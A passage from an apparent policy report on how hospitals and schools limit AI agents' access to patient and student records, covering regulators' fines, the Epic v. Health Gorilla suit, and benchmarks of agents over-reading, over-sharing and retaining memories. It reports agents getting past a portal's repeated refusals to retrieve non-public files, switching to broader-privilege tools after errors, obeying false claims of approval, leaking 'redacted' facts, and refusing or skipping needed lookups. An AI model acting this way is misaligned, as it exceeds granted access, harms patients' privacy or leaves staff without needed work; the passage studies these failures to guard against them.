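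The Court was dealing with staff and a primitive register, but a patient could have much the same difficulty proving a claim if a hospital's agent runs under a borrowed login or a shared technical account.

In 2018 Portugal's data protection regulator, the CNPD, fined the Barreiro Montijo hospital centre €400,000. The hospital had 985 active accounts with a doctor's profile but only 296 doctors. Some social workers had access meant for doctors, and a doctor could open the records of patients in any specialty. The hospital argued that it used the system the health ministry supplied and that many of the accounts belonged to temporary doctors. The CNPD rejected both arguments and held the hospital responsible for the access it granted. Its decision relied partly on the GDPR's principle of data minimisation. The surplus accounts resemble the former employee's login in the Illuminate case.

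The Haga hospital in The Hague kept better records of access than the Finnish hospital. In 2018 it found that dozens of employees had looked at a well-known Dutch woman's file without needing to, and it gave 85 of them official warnings. The Dutch regulator still fined the hospital €460,000 in 2019, because it didn't check the logs often enough and didn't require two-factor authentication, such as a staff pass and a password. The regulator also threatened further penalties of up to €300,000 if the hospital didn't improve. In 2021 a court reduced the fine to €350,000.

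In December 2020, Sweden's regulator published audits of eight care providers and fined seven of them between 2.5 million and 30 million kronor (roughly €250,000 to €3 million). Their main fault was giving staff access to records without first analysing needs and risks. Such an analysis identifies which information each group of staff needs for its work and what could happen to patients if the group can see more. Capio S:t Göran's, a privately run hospital in Stockholm, received the largest fine. The others fined included the Karolinska and Sahlgrenska university hospitals.

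The Portuguese and Swedish decisions are the most relevant to a hospital about to install an agent. In both countries the regulator objected to the access itself and didn't need to show that a particular employee had snooped. By the same reasoning, a hospital that gives its scheduling agent a doctor's access profile could breach the GDPR as soon as it grants the access, even if the agent never misuses it. The Swedish cases also suggest that the hospital should complete a written analysis before it grants access and keep it on file.

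### Networks that rely on a declared purpose

A hospital can use roles and care relationships to limit access by its own staff. But when a clinic in Ohio asks a hospital in Oregon for a patient's records, the hospital can't check the clinic's staff list or appointments. US exchange networks therefore have the requester declare a purpose, such as treatment, and the hospital's software can then release the records automatically.

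The two main networks are Carequality, which private organisations created, and TEFCA, a federal framework that Congress provided for in the 21st Century Cures Act. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Transfer Order* (2026) explains that contracts govern access to both. The contracts bind implementers, which are companies that connect others to the networks, and their customers. The hospital that holds a record therefore relies on an implementer, perhaps one it has never dealt with, to check that a supposed clinic really treats patients.

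"Treatment" is also the most valuable purpose to declare, because HIPAA's minimum necessary standard doesn't cover disclosures to providers for treatment. A false declaration can therefore remove both the limit on purpose and the limit on amount.

#### Epic's suit against Health Gorilla

In January 2026 Epic, a maker of electronic health record systems, sued Health Gorilla, a rival in connecting organizations to networks for sharing patient records, and several Health Gorilla customers in a federal court in California. The health IT provider OCHIN and three health systems (Trinity Health, UMass Memorial and Reid Health) joined the suit. The plaintiffs allege that the customers obtained nearly 300,000 patient records by claiming to treat the patients, and then used the records for profit, for example by marketing them to lawyers seeking people to join mass lawsuits. They also allege that Health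 Gorilla let these companies onto the networks despite clear warning signs.

TechTarget's *Epic v. Health Gorilla* describes the alleged methods, which include shell companies, fictitious websites and fake provider identification numbers. One defendant, RavillaMed, allegedly took more than 17,000 records from Epic's customers in August 2025 and another 10,000 in October. A real clinic would normally send its own records back to other providers, but RavillaMed sent back far fewer than it took. Epic also alleges that defendants put clinically useless documents into the networks to appear to be treating people.

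Real and false requests had the same declared purpose, so the plaintiffs rely on traffic patterns to tell them apart. That is sensible, but the junk documents show how easily a dishonest company can respond to such a check, and a language model could write much more convincing documents.

Health Gorilla rejects the allegations. It says it suspended the connections in question and began investigating as soon as it learned of Epic's concerns, and that Epic built its case on facts Health Gorilla had volunteered. It also accuses Epic of using the suit to discourage competition. In February it asked the court to dismiss the case. RavillaMed and another defendant, LlamaLab, filed their own motion. In both motions, the defendants argue that Epic should have gone through the networks' contractual dispute process before suing (Keeler, 2026, *Health Gorilla*).

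GuardDog Telehealth, another customer, agreed to a judgment with the plaintiffs. In it, GuardDog admitted that it had planned to provide chronic care and remote monitoring but that this "did not happen", and that throughout its existence it had instead requested, reviewed and summarised medical records and passed them to law firms. It also said it had understood that Health Gorilla knew about this business. The court entered the judgment on March 20, according to Epic's *Federal Court Enters Judgment and Issues Permanent Injunction Against GuardDog* (2026). The judgment permanently bars GuardDog from requesting records through either network and gave it a week to delete what it had obtained.

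Before the court approved the judgment, GuardDog gave a different account in a joint press release with Health Gorilla. A co-owner said the patients had signed HIPAA authorisations and the company had requested the records to help treat them, whether or not they had hired a law firm. Health Gorilla says GuardDog told it the same in 21 recorded meetings. The authorisations don't establish that the records were requested for treatment, though. A patient can authorise a hospital to send her records to a lawyer, but authorisation is a different legal basis from treatment, and the requester should state which one applies.

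Epic accused SelfRx, which manages chronic conditions, of retrieving more than 100,000 records, over a third of the total, but dropped the claims in June 2026. SelfRx said it did not know who had taken the records (Olsen, 2026, *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical record misuse lawsuit*).

The Sequoia Project's *Epic Systems Corporation v. Health Gorilla* lists the rest of the suit as pending. Patients have also brought class actions. In August 2026 the judicial panel sent nine of them to a single judge in southern Florida and said it intended to add Epic's suit, although the parties may object. Some of the patients are also suing Epic and the hospitals, alleging that they didn't adequately protect the records. Trinity and Reid, which accuse Health Gorilla in one case, are therefore defendants in another. A hospital that releases records automatically can't assume that a requester's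 false declaration will protect it.

### Which of these controls would work on an agent?

None of the enforcement cases above involved an AI agent reading data, so answering this question requires looking at why each control works on people.

Broad access roles have been tolerable because people open few records. The 23 Yakima guards had no job-related reason to read any patient's chart, but they opened the records of only 419 patients, about 18 per guard. An agent with one guard's login could open that many in a few minutes, so a hospital's years of getting by with broad roles are not evidence that those roles are safe.

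Training, signed statements and sanctions depend on people wanting to keep their jobs. UCLA's repeated firings show that these measures did not always work even on people, although a simple warning can be very effective, as it was in the email trial. An agent has no job to lose, but the hospital can still discipline whoever gave it too much access. The hospital can also revoke the agent's credential immediately, which is easier than suspending a nurse.

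Break the glass works poorly for agents. Having to type a reason makes a person pause, and a reviewer can spot a lazy or evasive answer. An agent could write a fluent, specific reason every time, even when it is wrong, so the log would look better but be less useful to the reviewer. A hospital could instead require a reference that software can check, such as an appointment or an order for the patient. If no such reference exists, the agent should stop and ask a staff member, who can break the glass if the patient needs it.

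Log-review software that flags unusual behaviour by comparing a nurse with other nurses has nothing suitable to compare an agent with, and a human reviewer can't read through the log entries of an agent that opens hundreds of charts an hour. Fabbri and LeFevre's approach should work better for agents, because it looks in the hospital's data for an explanation of each access, regardless of how the user behaves. It would still need the more detailed logs described earlier, which record the fields returned, to catch an agent that opens the right chart but reads too much of it.

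Of the limits hospitals place on staff access, requiring a care relationship works best for AI agents, because the hospital can check its system for an appointment whether a person or an agent requests the record. But the hospital must link the agent only to the patient in the current task, rather than to a nurse and every patient on her ward.

The reliability of a declared purpose depends on the requester's honesty and its fear of exclusion or a lawsuit. An agent could declare a false purpose without anyone having lied. A developer might set "treatment" as the default because it gets the fullest response, and the agent would then attach it to a billing query. Epic's suit pleads both fraud and breach of contract, but fraud generally requires someone to have known that the statement was false. A hospital that received such a request would probably have a better claim in contract, if it could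 work out whose agent had sent it.

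## How much data does an agent need for a task, and how much does it take?

The limits in all three laws depend on what a purpose requires, which institutions have mostly judged for themselves. With an agent, they can also measure it by comparing a log of the fields its tools returned with a list of what the task required. The comparison reveals over-reading, where the agent fetches data the task did not need, and over-sharing, where it uses or sends such data, for example in an email or a web form.

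### Counting the excess

Each kind of excess has a simple ratio:

- over-reading = items fetched but not needed ÷ all items fetched
- over-sharing = items sent but not needed ÷ all items sent

Suppose a nurse asks an agent to message a patient's family doctor about whether the patient's diabetes is under control. The task needs two blood test results. The agent fetches the complete record, which has 20 fields. It didn't need 18 of them, so its over-reading is 90%. Its message contains the two results, the patient's home address and an old diagnosis of depression. The doctor didn't need the last two of these four items for this task, so its over-sharing is 50%. If the agent had left out the address and the diagnosis, its over-sharing would be zero, but its over-reading would still be 90%. HIPAA and the GDPR both apply to what the agent reads, whatever its message contains.

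An agent that refuses every task never over-reads, so a fair test also has to count the needed items the agent failed to fetch. If the agent had found only one of the two blood results, it would have missed 50% of what it needed.

These ratios are crude because they count an HIV test and a postcode equally, and count a doctor's note as one item even if it contains fifty facts. Most researchers instead report the share of tasks in which the agent took anything it didn't need, but that doesn't reflect how much it took. An agent that fetches one unneeded phone number in each of ten tasks scores 100%, while an agent that downloads every patient's record in only one of them scores 10%. A hospital should look at both measures.

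The harder problem is deciding what a task needs. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a workable test, which counts an item as necessary only if the agent can't complete the task correctly without it. Data that would only confirm an answer or add context doesn't pass. In one of the paper's cases, a user asks for a scholarship report, a Word file with a student's grades, research record and financial need. A spreadsheet with the same name adds details of psychiatric treatment and a dormitory complaint. The scholarship committee can review the application without the spreadsheet, so an agent that opens it is over-reading.

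This test is probably stricter than the law. A doctor often wants a second result to confirm the first, and HIPAA's reasonable-efforts standard allows for that. Zhang and colleagues recommend that in a real workplace the workflow's owner, rather than the agent, set the minimum together with someone such as a privacy reviewer.

### Do agents fetch more than they need?

Zhang and colleagues wrote 1,182 cases with invented records, covering 16 areas that include healthcare and education, and tested ten models on them. Nobody tried to trick the agents, and every case could be answered correctly using only the minimum necessary data. In one healthcare case, the agent could request two blood sugar measures by name or all fields with an asterisk. The asterisk also returned the patient's national identity number and home address.

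All ten agents over-read, fetching unneeded sensitive data in anywhere from 7% of cases (a small Llama model) to 52% (Claude Sonnet 4). An instruction to avoid such data reduced over-reading in all five models tested, but more than half of it remained. When the researchers asked each agent a follow-up question after the task, the agents revealed the sensitive detail in 17% to 58% of cases. Some of those cases involved no detected over-reading, so the two figures measure different things.

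Models that completed more tasks also tended to over-read more, with a rank correlation of 0.82. This may be because an agent that explores widely finds more answers and also opens more files. But the sample was only ten models, and GPT-5.1, which had the second-highest completion rate, over-read in only 21% of cases. Newer models have replaced all ten, so the percentages are out of date. They also don't estimate how often models over-read in everyday use, because the researchers built each case around an opportunity to over-read.

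A later test gave more mixed results. In *Accessed, never disclosed*, Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026) ran 374,000 trials with five models and 100 invented patients. Five of their nine tasks, such as staging kidney disease or checking for drug interactions, required no names or other identifiers. The agent had two tools for clinical information and lab results, and a third that returned ten types of identifying detail, including the patient's address and social security number. The researchers varied the privacy instructions and the wording of the request, which could be plain, claim urgency, tell the agent to ignore privacy rules or falsely state that someone had approved every tool call.

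DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3.6-Plus called the identifier tool unnecessarily in 10.5% to 24.4% of trials, excluding trials whose instructions told them to gather everything. Their rates were about 1% or less with a plain request and 43% to 76% with the false claim of approval. Claude Opus 4.8 never called the tool for these five tasks, and GPT-5.5 almost never did unless its instructions told it to gather everything.

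Even under the strictest privacy policy, 48% to 93% of the first three models' unneeded lookups left no identifier in the final answer. A hospital that checks only what its agents write would miss roughly half or more of them.

When Claude Opus 4.8's instructions said not to access identifiers unless strictly necessary, it also skipped 15.4% of the lookups that the other four tasks required, such as finding a patient's record number. A test that measured only over-reading would give that agent a perfect score, even though it would fail some of the staff who relied on it.

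The test counts only calls to the identifier tool, so an agent could read every diagnosis in a patient's history to stage her kidney disease and still get a perfect score. The models also saw a warning in the tool's description that access was restricted, and a real database may have no such warning. Doctors' notes mix names with clinical facts, so a hospital can't separate the two just by offering different tools.

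Most benchmarks of medical agents don't seem to score excess access. Lee and colleagues observe that current evaluations concentrate on whether the final answer is accurate and safe. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) has agents retrieve evidence from one patient's chart at a time and logs every call, but it uses the log to check whether the evidence supports the agent's report. The same log could be used to score over-reading if clinicians listed what each case needed. *EHR-Complex* (2026) protects the patients in the experiment by using de-identified records and making researchers sign a data use agreement, but these measures don't show what an agent would read on a hospital's wards. There is even less evidence for student records, because education is just one field among many in tests such as *PrivacyPeek*.

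### When a narrower tool would do

An agent may also get too much data by choosing a tool with broader permissions than the task needs. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, wrote 544 scenarios with six tools each. Three tools had ordinary permissions and three had broader ones, but any of the six could do the job alone. For example, to answer a question about a calendar, an agent might choose between a tool that reads the calendar and one that searches the user's whole workspace, including emails and files. The researchers made the ordinary tools return temporary errors to see how agents would react.

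An agent failed a scenario if it used a broader tool before trying all three ordinary ones. Six of the eleven models failed more than 30% of scenarios. In education, the failure rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 65% for Qwen3-8B, and in healthcare the same two models failed 1.5% and 65% of scenarios. Agents turned to broader tools much more often after errors. GPT-5.2 started with a broader tool in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one after trying one ordinary tool in 13 scenarios and after trying two in 35. If a hospital database times out, an agent could therefore switch to an administrator's tool that returns far more data than the task requires.

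Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the scenarios on eight models and pointed out that this way of counting is lenient, because an agent passed if it tried each ordinary tool once and then switched to a broader one, even though every ordinary tool would have worked on a second attempt. They also tried labelling each tool with its privilege level and instructing the agent to prefer the lowest. In the best result, the share of scenarios that an agent completed without any broader tool rose from 19% to 51%. In the other 49%, the agent still used a broader tool or didn't finish.

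A tool's power is only a rough guide to how much data it returns, because some broad tools can make more changes without reading any more data. Yang and colleagues found failure rates between 1% and 55% for excessive data exposure, one of the five types of risk in the scenarios.

### What agents pass on

*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of over-sharing. It gave web agents 246 tasks on working copies of a shopping site, Reddit and GitLab, a site for software projects. Each task came with a chat, emails or notes containing both information the agent needed and sensitive information it didn't. In one task, the agent had to approve a colleague's code change. The chat also mentioned that someone called Rachel would be away, and the agent included this in its comment. The researchers put this material in the context window, so the agents couldn't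 avoid reading it, and the test measures only what they shared.

Agents built on three GPT-4 models leaked sensitive information in 25% to 46% of tasks, while the Llama and Claude agents leaked it in 10% to 12%. Adding a prompt that explained which data were sensitive and gave worked examples lowered the rate for all six agents to between 6% and 18%. It also made them slightly worse at their tasks, mostly because they began refusing harmless requests. GPT-4o's success rate, for example, fell from 45.5% to 41.5%.

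All of these models are long out of date. None completed even half the tasks, so an agent could sometimes avoid leaking a secret by failing the task. The pattern of where leaks occurred may hold up better. At least one agent leaked in 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a Reddit post, but in only 1 of the 26 that involved adding a product to a wish list. Long free text gives an agent more opportunity to include something it shouldn't. By analogy, a school should check an agent that drafts letters to parents more closely than one that books rooms.

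The paper also reports that models appear much more careful when researchers ask them whether sharing something would be appropriate than when they act as agents. That comparison seems to contain a mistake, because its scores for acting agents match the paper's figures for task success, not privacy. With the privacy scores from the main results, GPT-4o still does better when asked (92%) than when acting (64%), but both Llama models do better when acting. Either way, asking a model about privacy is a poor substitute for observing what it does.

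### How little can a model work with?

A model can't over-share data it never receives. Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, searched for the least revealing version of a prompt that still produced a good answer. Software marked identifying details, such as names, places and dates, and each could then be kept, made more general ("New York" becomes "a city in the U.S.") or deleted. The search began with the version that hid the most and restored details step by step until the answer was good enough. Formally, it looked for the set of choices *a* that maximizes Priv(*a*), the privacy of the prompt, while keeping Util(*a*), the quality of the answer, at or above a minimum γ.

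The experiment covered nine models and 533 prompts from real chatbot conversations and from medical and legal question sets. For GPT-5 on the conversations, the search could delete 86% of the marked details and generalise another 9%, leaving 6% unchanged. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model, 70% had to stay unchanged. On the medical and legal questions, the search could delete 98% of the details for GPT-4.1.

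The details in this experiment identify people, but much of a chart is clinical facts that the agent has to reason about, so a hospital shouldn't conclude that its agent can do without 86% of a chart. The researchers also kept only the medical and legal questions that all nine models answered correctly five times in a row. That was a sensible way to isolate the effect of removing details, but it excluded the hard cases where an obscure detail is most likely to matter.

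In a second experiment, the researchers had the models choose what to keep, generalise or delete. Most choices revealed more than the minimum the search had found for GPT-5, and on the medical questions nearly all did. The models tended to generalise details they could have deleted. So a model that does a task well can still be bad at judging how much data the task needs, which is a strong reason for people to set the minimum in advance. Kochar and colleagues would tie that minimum to the task a user has authorised, not to a purpose the company defines.

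Some tasks don't require the agent to see any records. *ClinQueryAgent* (2026) describes an agent for planning health services in Nottinghamshire, England, that writes database queries but has no tool for reading patient data. A member of staff opens a link and runs the query under their own permissions. The agent therefore can't read more patient data than it needs, although the staff member may still see more than they need. This works for counting patients with diabetes but wouldn't work for summarising one patient's history.

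### Agents in real hospitals

Public evidence from real deployments is much weaker, because it concerns what agents can reach, not how much they read. In September 2026 Imprivata, which sells identity and access software, published a survey of 250 US health leaders. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that 72% said AI tools or agents were going into use without formal IT approval, and 28% said their organisation already had agents in production. According to a consultant's commentary, *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* (Brinsa, 2026), the 72% said this happened "at least occasionally", so the figure doesn't mean that 72% of agents are unapproved.

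In clinical work, 35% of the surveyed organisations run agents under clinicians' delegated identities, and another 46% combine these with service accounts, which belong to software instead of a person. Neither figure measures how narrow the agents' permissions are. Of the leaders surveyed, 86% were fairly confident that they could fully control what agents do, which is hard to reconcile with the unapproved tools.

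Imprivata benefits if hospitals worry about agents' access. Brinsa notes that Imprivata's report ends with a product pitch and gives no response rate, questionnaire or account of how the survey recruited people. The results are a reasonable sign that agents often work under staff identities, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025) describes a small breach at a Canadian hospital, based on what the hospital reported. A doctor left the hospital in June 2023, but nobody removed his personal email address from the invitation to its online hepatology rounds, where doctors discuss patients with liver disease. In September 2024 he installed Otter.ai, an AI note-taker that could read his personal calendar. On September 23 the note-taker joined the rounds, recorded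 the discussion of seven patients, including their names, diagnoses and treatment, and emailed out a summary with access to the transcript. Scassa's *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* points out that the doctor himself had not attended the rounds since he left.

Bettelheim writes that the summary went to 65 people. According to the hospital, 65 people were on the recipient list, but some may not have received the email. Of the 65, 53 said they had deleted it or never received it, and the other 12 appeared to have left the hospital. By the ratio above, the note-taker's over-reading was 100%, because a doctor who had left the hospital had no task there that required any of the data.

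*Provincial Regulator Weighs in on AI Transcription Tools After Hospital Privacy Breach* (2026), by the law firm Carters, fairly presents the breach as an example of the risks of unapproved AI tools. Removing the doctor's address from the calendar invitation would have prevented the breach. A staff ban would have done little, because he no longer worked at the hospital. The hospital also blocked such tools on its own network, but this note-taker belonged to someone outside it. The commissioner's office recommended that the hospital check whether departing staff lose access to calendar invitations, and that hosts admit each participant by hand when a meeting covers patients. It also criticised the hospital for leaving it to the doctor to ask Otter.ai to delete the recording. He never replied, and the hospital had no confirmation that the company had deleted anything.

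### When too little data does harm

An agent with too little data can also hurt people. Suppose a hospital limits its scheduling agent to six data fields, and the agent books an MRI scan for a man with a pacemaker. The scanner's magnet can interfere with some pacemakers, but none of the six fields shows that he has one. Staff should notice before the scan, but his safety would depend on that last check, and he would lose his appointment and perhaps wait weeks for another.

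This example also shows a weakness in the test of removing one item at a time. An agent can book a scan correctly for most patients without knowing about implants, so someone who examined those cases individually would call the implant field unnecessary. But the hospital doesn't know in advance which patients the field will matter for, so it should judge what is necessary for the type of task, across all the patients it might involve. The agent still doesn't need a full cardiac history, because a field with the note "implant: call radiology before booking" would be enough. The GDPR supports this approach, since it requires data to be adequate as well as limited.

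Withholding data from an agent can make privacy worse. *GapLeak* (2026) reports that web agents with missing information tend to turn to sources they can reach but aren't authorised to use, and that manipulated websites can then get the agents to disclose what they have gathered. Brinsa describes a real incident from June 2026, when a government statistics portal kept refusing requests from an OpenAI agent researching spending on medicines in Australia. The agent found another way in and retrieved non-public files, although officials said it didn't appear to have taken personal data. Narrowing what an agent is supposed to read therefore helps only if the hospital also blocks access to the rest.

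US law also penalises some withholding of health data. The information-blocking rules of the 21st Century Cures Act bar healthcare providers, developers of certified health record software and exchange networks from practices likely to interfere with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information. The rules exempt practices that another law requires, as well as practices that protect privacy or prevent harm, if they meet the conditions of the relevant exception. Developers and networks risk penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A provider breaks the rules only if it knows that its practice is unreasonable, and it can then lose some of its Medicare payments.

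These rules conflict with the minimum necessary standard less than they might seem to. If an insurer asks for a whole chart to pay one bill, HIPAA requires the hospital to limit what it sends, so the limit isn't information blocking. But the standard doesn't cover disclosures to another provider for treatment. If a hospital's agent answers a cardiologist's request with a short selection "to minimise data", the hospital can't use the standard to justify this, and it may be blocking information if the cardiologist needed the rest. Limiting what the hospital's own scheduling agent can see is much safer, because staff can still open the full record. This last point is an inference.

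It is unclear whether models give better answers with a whole record or with a selected part of it. Lee and colleagues found no clear improvement when agents had also fetched identifiers, but an identifier such as a passport number would not be likely to help with staging kidney disease. Zhou and colleagues removed only identifying details and not diagnoses, so their study doesn't settle the question either. A whole record could plausibly help or hurt, because it contains the allergy that a selection might omit but may also contain an outdated list of medicines that the model mistakes for the current one.

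A hospital can test this on its own agent by running the same past cases with the full chart and with the selection, then asking clinicians to compare the results. A random sample of cases needs to be large because the most dangerous omissions are rare. If a hidden contraindication (a reason not to give a treatment) affects one patient in 200, a random sample of 100 patients has a 61% chance of including none (0.995^100 ≈ 0.61). The hospital would need about 600 patients for a 95% chance of including at least one. It would be better to add patients with known contraindications to the test.

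## What happens when an agent carries information from one session to the next?

A hospital can limit what its agent fetches for each task and still lose control of the data if the agent remembers earlier tasks. Suppose an agent drafts a letter referring a woman with a hand tremor to a neurologist. Her record shows that she takes lithium, a drug doctors prescribe mainly for bipolar disorder. Lithium can cause tremor, so the neurologist needs to know she takes it. Two weeks later, the same agent books her a hearing test. The scheduling tool returns only six fields, none of which mentions her medication, but the agent saved the note "takes lithium" from the earlier task and can still use it.

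### Who writes a memory, and what does deleting it remove?

Agent products keep information between sessions in several ways, and many combine them. The simplest is a list of saved facts, such as "takes lithium". A user can ask the agent to remember something, but the model often saves facts without being asked. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) cites earlier research in which users had not initiated 96% of ChatGPT's memory entries. The software often places the whole list at the start of the model's input in every new conversation, whatever the conversation is about. Deleting a fact from the list may not delete the conversation it came from.

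Summaries of past chats are longer. The model writes them after a conversation or at set intervals, and the software retrieves them when they seem relevant. A summary can remain after the user deletes the original conversation.

A searchable store holds the text of old conversations, often word for word. The software fills it automatically and searches it for passages similar to each new request. Deleting one passage may leave others that state or imply the same thing.

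A shared team memory stores information from conversations with several people, so the agent can repeat something a nurse told it when a receptionist asks a question. Deletion is harder here because one entry may combine what several people said about several patients, and someone has to decide who may remove it.

Software also writes logs, for security and for finding faults. Agents don't normally recall these logs, but staff and suppliers can read them, and deleting a memory may leave the log untouched. Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) built a prototype called MilaMem for *HEAMS*, a set of tests for memory systems. MilaMem hides a deleted memory from searches but keeps it in a raw log. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes another system that keeps every old version for auditing but leaves outdated ones out of normal searches. Hiding a memory wouldn't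 satisfy a duty to erase it, so a hospital should ask its supplier whether "forget" erases data or only hides it.

### Do models reveal remembered facts in the wrong setting?

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested which remembered facts models reveal when they write messages for ten invented people. Each person had about 147 remembered facts on subjects such as health, money, legal trouble and relationships, and about 46 tasks, such as writing to a landlord or applying for a loan. GPT-5 labelled each fact as necessary or inappropriate for each task, answering in turn as someone with strong, moderate and little concern for privacy. The researchers used only the labels on which all three personas agreed. Eight models then received all of a person's facts and wrote each message five times, and another model checked which facts the messages revealed.

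| Model | Facts revealed at least once where inappropriate | Necessary facts included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| o3 | 39% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 47% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69% | 58% |

The first measure is a worst case, because a single inappropriate disclosure in any of a person's messages counts against the model. If a model reveals a fact with probability *p* each time, the chance that it does so at least once in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A 2% risk per message therefore becomes a 55% risk over 40 messages. GPT-5 had revealed 0.1% of the facts inappropriately after one task and 9.6% after 40, with one attempt at each task. A worst-case measure suits medical secrets because revealing a diagnosis to a landlord, for example, can't be undone.

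Models often chose the right subject but shared too much about it. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office 82% of the financial facts the office needed, but also 14% of the financial facts it shouldn't have received. Models also shared unrelated facts, as when a message describing symptoms to an emergency room mentioned legal fees and a withheld bonus.

Telling GPT-5 to be more careful made it leave out necessary facts as well as inappropriate ones. Adding more inappropriate facts to its memory increased violations but didn't change the share of necessary facts it included in its messages. This is a good argument for keeping memories short.

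All eight models are old, but newer studies have also found leaks. Goel and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna, with its reasoning switched off, 729 similar writing tasks. It revealed inappropriate information in 3% of them without memory and in 58% to 72% with memory, depending on which of five memory systems it used. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that further training a model to be helpful can also make it volunteer private memories, for example by mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A hospital that trains a model on its own letters should therefore retest it afterwards.

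#### When several people share the memory

*GateMem* (2026) tests agents whose memory serves a whole hospital, school, office or household. Some of its 2,218 questions come from people who are allowed only part of the answer. For example, a patient's relative may be allowed to know when an appointment is but not what a blood test showed.

When GPT-5.4 had the entire history in its input, it correctly answered 91% of the legitimate medical questions and 86% of the legitimate education questions. It mishandled 10% of the medical questions and 13% of the education questions it should have refused or answered only in part. With Mem0, a system that extracts short facts from conversations, it correctly answered only 38% of the legitimate medical questions and mishandled 28% of the restricted ones. So condensing a conversation doesn't necessarily make it safer. A short fact may lose the context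 that shows who was allowed to know it, although the test doesn't establish that this caused the difference.

The failures were often subtle. In one case, a relative asked whether a patient's chart was the dermatology chart or the one about a sexually transmitted infection. An agent using another memory system labelled its answer redacted, then confirmed that the chart was about the infection.

### Conclusions that no single session contained

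An agent can also reveal something that nobody told it. Suppose a user asks it to note the date of an appointment in one session, mentions a booking code in another, and in a third shows it a public directory in which that code stands for a counselling programme at a named clinic. The agent can infer from the three sessions together, but not from any one of them alone, that the user is having counselling. If the user then asks for a packing list for the appointment, the agent may mention the counselling, although the list doesn't require it.

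*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) introduces MemJoin, a benchmark of 288 invented cases. In each case, the full session history links a person to a sensitive service, a place and a date. Three models had to agree that no single session established the link, and at least two had to recover it from the full history. Six memory systems then processed the sessions in order, and a model used what they retrieved to carry out an ordinary task. The model was instructed not to volunteer private facts that the task didn't need. A case counted as a disclosure if at least two of three replies stated the service, place and date together and linked them to the right person.

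With the main model, Qwen3.5-9B, disclosure rates ranged from 5.9% for LangMem to 13.9% for A-Mem. The rate was 22.9% when the model received every old conversation and zero when it received none. Across seven models and their reasoning settings, rates for retrieved memories ranged from 0.7% to 20.1%.

These rates understate partial disclosures, since a reply that revealed the counselling but not the date didn't count. They also don't measure how often such disclosures happen in practice, because the researchers planted a secret in every history. The models were fairly small (3 to 31 billion parameters), and with retrieved memories the main one met the strict standard for completing the task in only 14% to 20% of cases. Other models graded the replies, and the researchers haven't yet had people systematically check them.

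A further experiment suggests that the disclosures depended on the links between records as well as their contents. The researchers replaced shared names and identifiers, so that the records no longer obviously concerned the same person, but left the service, place and date visible. Over 207 such cases, disclosure fell from 15.0% to 1.9% for MemGPT and from 16.4% to 7.7% for A-Mem.

A hospital that screens each memory before the agent saves it might still store enough to expose a patient's treatment. The filter might block "takes lithium" but allow "blood test every three months" and "Clinic 4 on Tuesday". If a later session reveals that Clinic 4 is the psychiatric clinic, these details could together suggest that the patient takes lithium. Masking personal details in the memories prevented every counted disclosure in MemJoin for the two systems tested, but it cut the share of tasks A-Mem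 completed from 20% to 5%. A stricter privacy instruction roughly halved disclosures for MemGPT but barely reduced them for A-Mem.

### What commercial agents keep

In June and July 2026, Jarin and colleagues audited free accounts with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion chatbot Replika. They invented two people with about 83 personal details each, and chose unusual values so that a correct answer was unlikely to be a guess. The invented users mentioned these details in ordinary chats without asking the agent to remember anything. The researchers then deleted the chat history but left the saved memory in place. They looked at whatever memory page the product offered and asked the agent about each detail.

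ChatGPT kept 81% of the details, Copilot 40%, Gemini 34% and Claude 31%. Pasting in text that contained a phrase such as "remember this" raised Copilot's share to 65% and Claude's to 47%. A clerk could accidentally do the same by pasting in a colleague's email that contains such a phrase.

Users could see much less than the agents had stored, and they can't ask a company to delete details they don't know it has. ChatGPT's memory page showed 40% of the details from the ordinary chats, about half as many as the audit uncovered. Gemini and Copilot showed none.

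The researchers also deleted everything, waited 48 hours and asked again. After the ordinary chats, ChatGPT still gave the right detail in response to direct questions 27% of the time, Copilot 24% and Replika 13%. Claude and Gemini did so less than 1% of the time, but this rose to 5% and 8% after the chats with pasted text. Some of this may be slow deletion, since the researchers waited only two days and a company may take a month to remove data. Some correct answers may also be lucky guesses, which are more likely for a detail such as relationship status than for a passport number. Even with these possible explanations, it isn't safe to assume that a deleted memory is gone.

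In a final test, Gemini could send email on the user's behalf. Given prompts that could cause it to reveal its memories, it sent 59 of the 83 details to an outside recipient at least once, including a home address and treatment after a miscarriage. The test shows that such a leak is possible but doesn't measure how common it is.

Researchers who test agents with invented users know every fact they gave the agent, so they can trace a leak without exposing a real patient. They can also give several products exactly the same information. But these tests can't show how often agents leak in everyday work, because researchers fill the invented lives with secrets. In *CIMemories*, each person had three major events, such as an affair or a promotion, and facts from nine parts of life. Real histories are messier, contain other people's information and may have fewer dramatic secrets, so the true rate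 could be higher or lower. A test using two invented people with free accounts also can't show what a hospital would get under a negotiated contract.

### Following the lithium from one task to the next

The agent first reads about the lithium because the referral requires it, so HIPAA's minimum necessary standard allows the reading. The GDPR would allow it too if the hospital has a legal basis and can rely on the exception for medical care.

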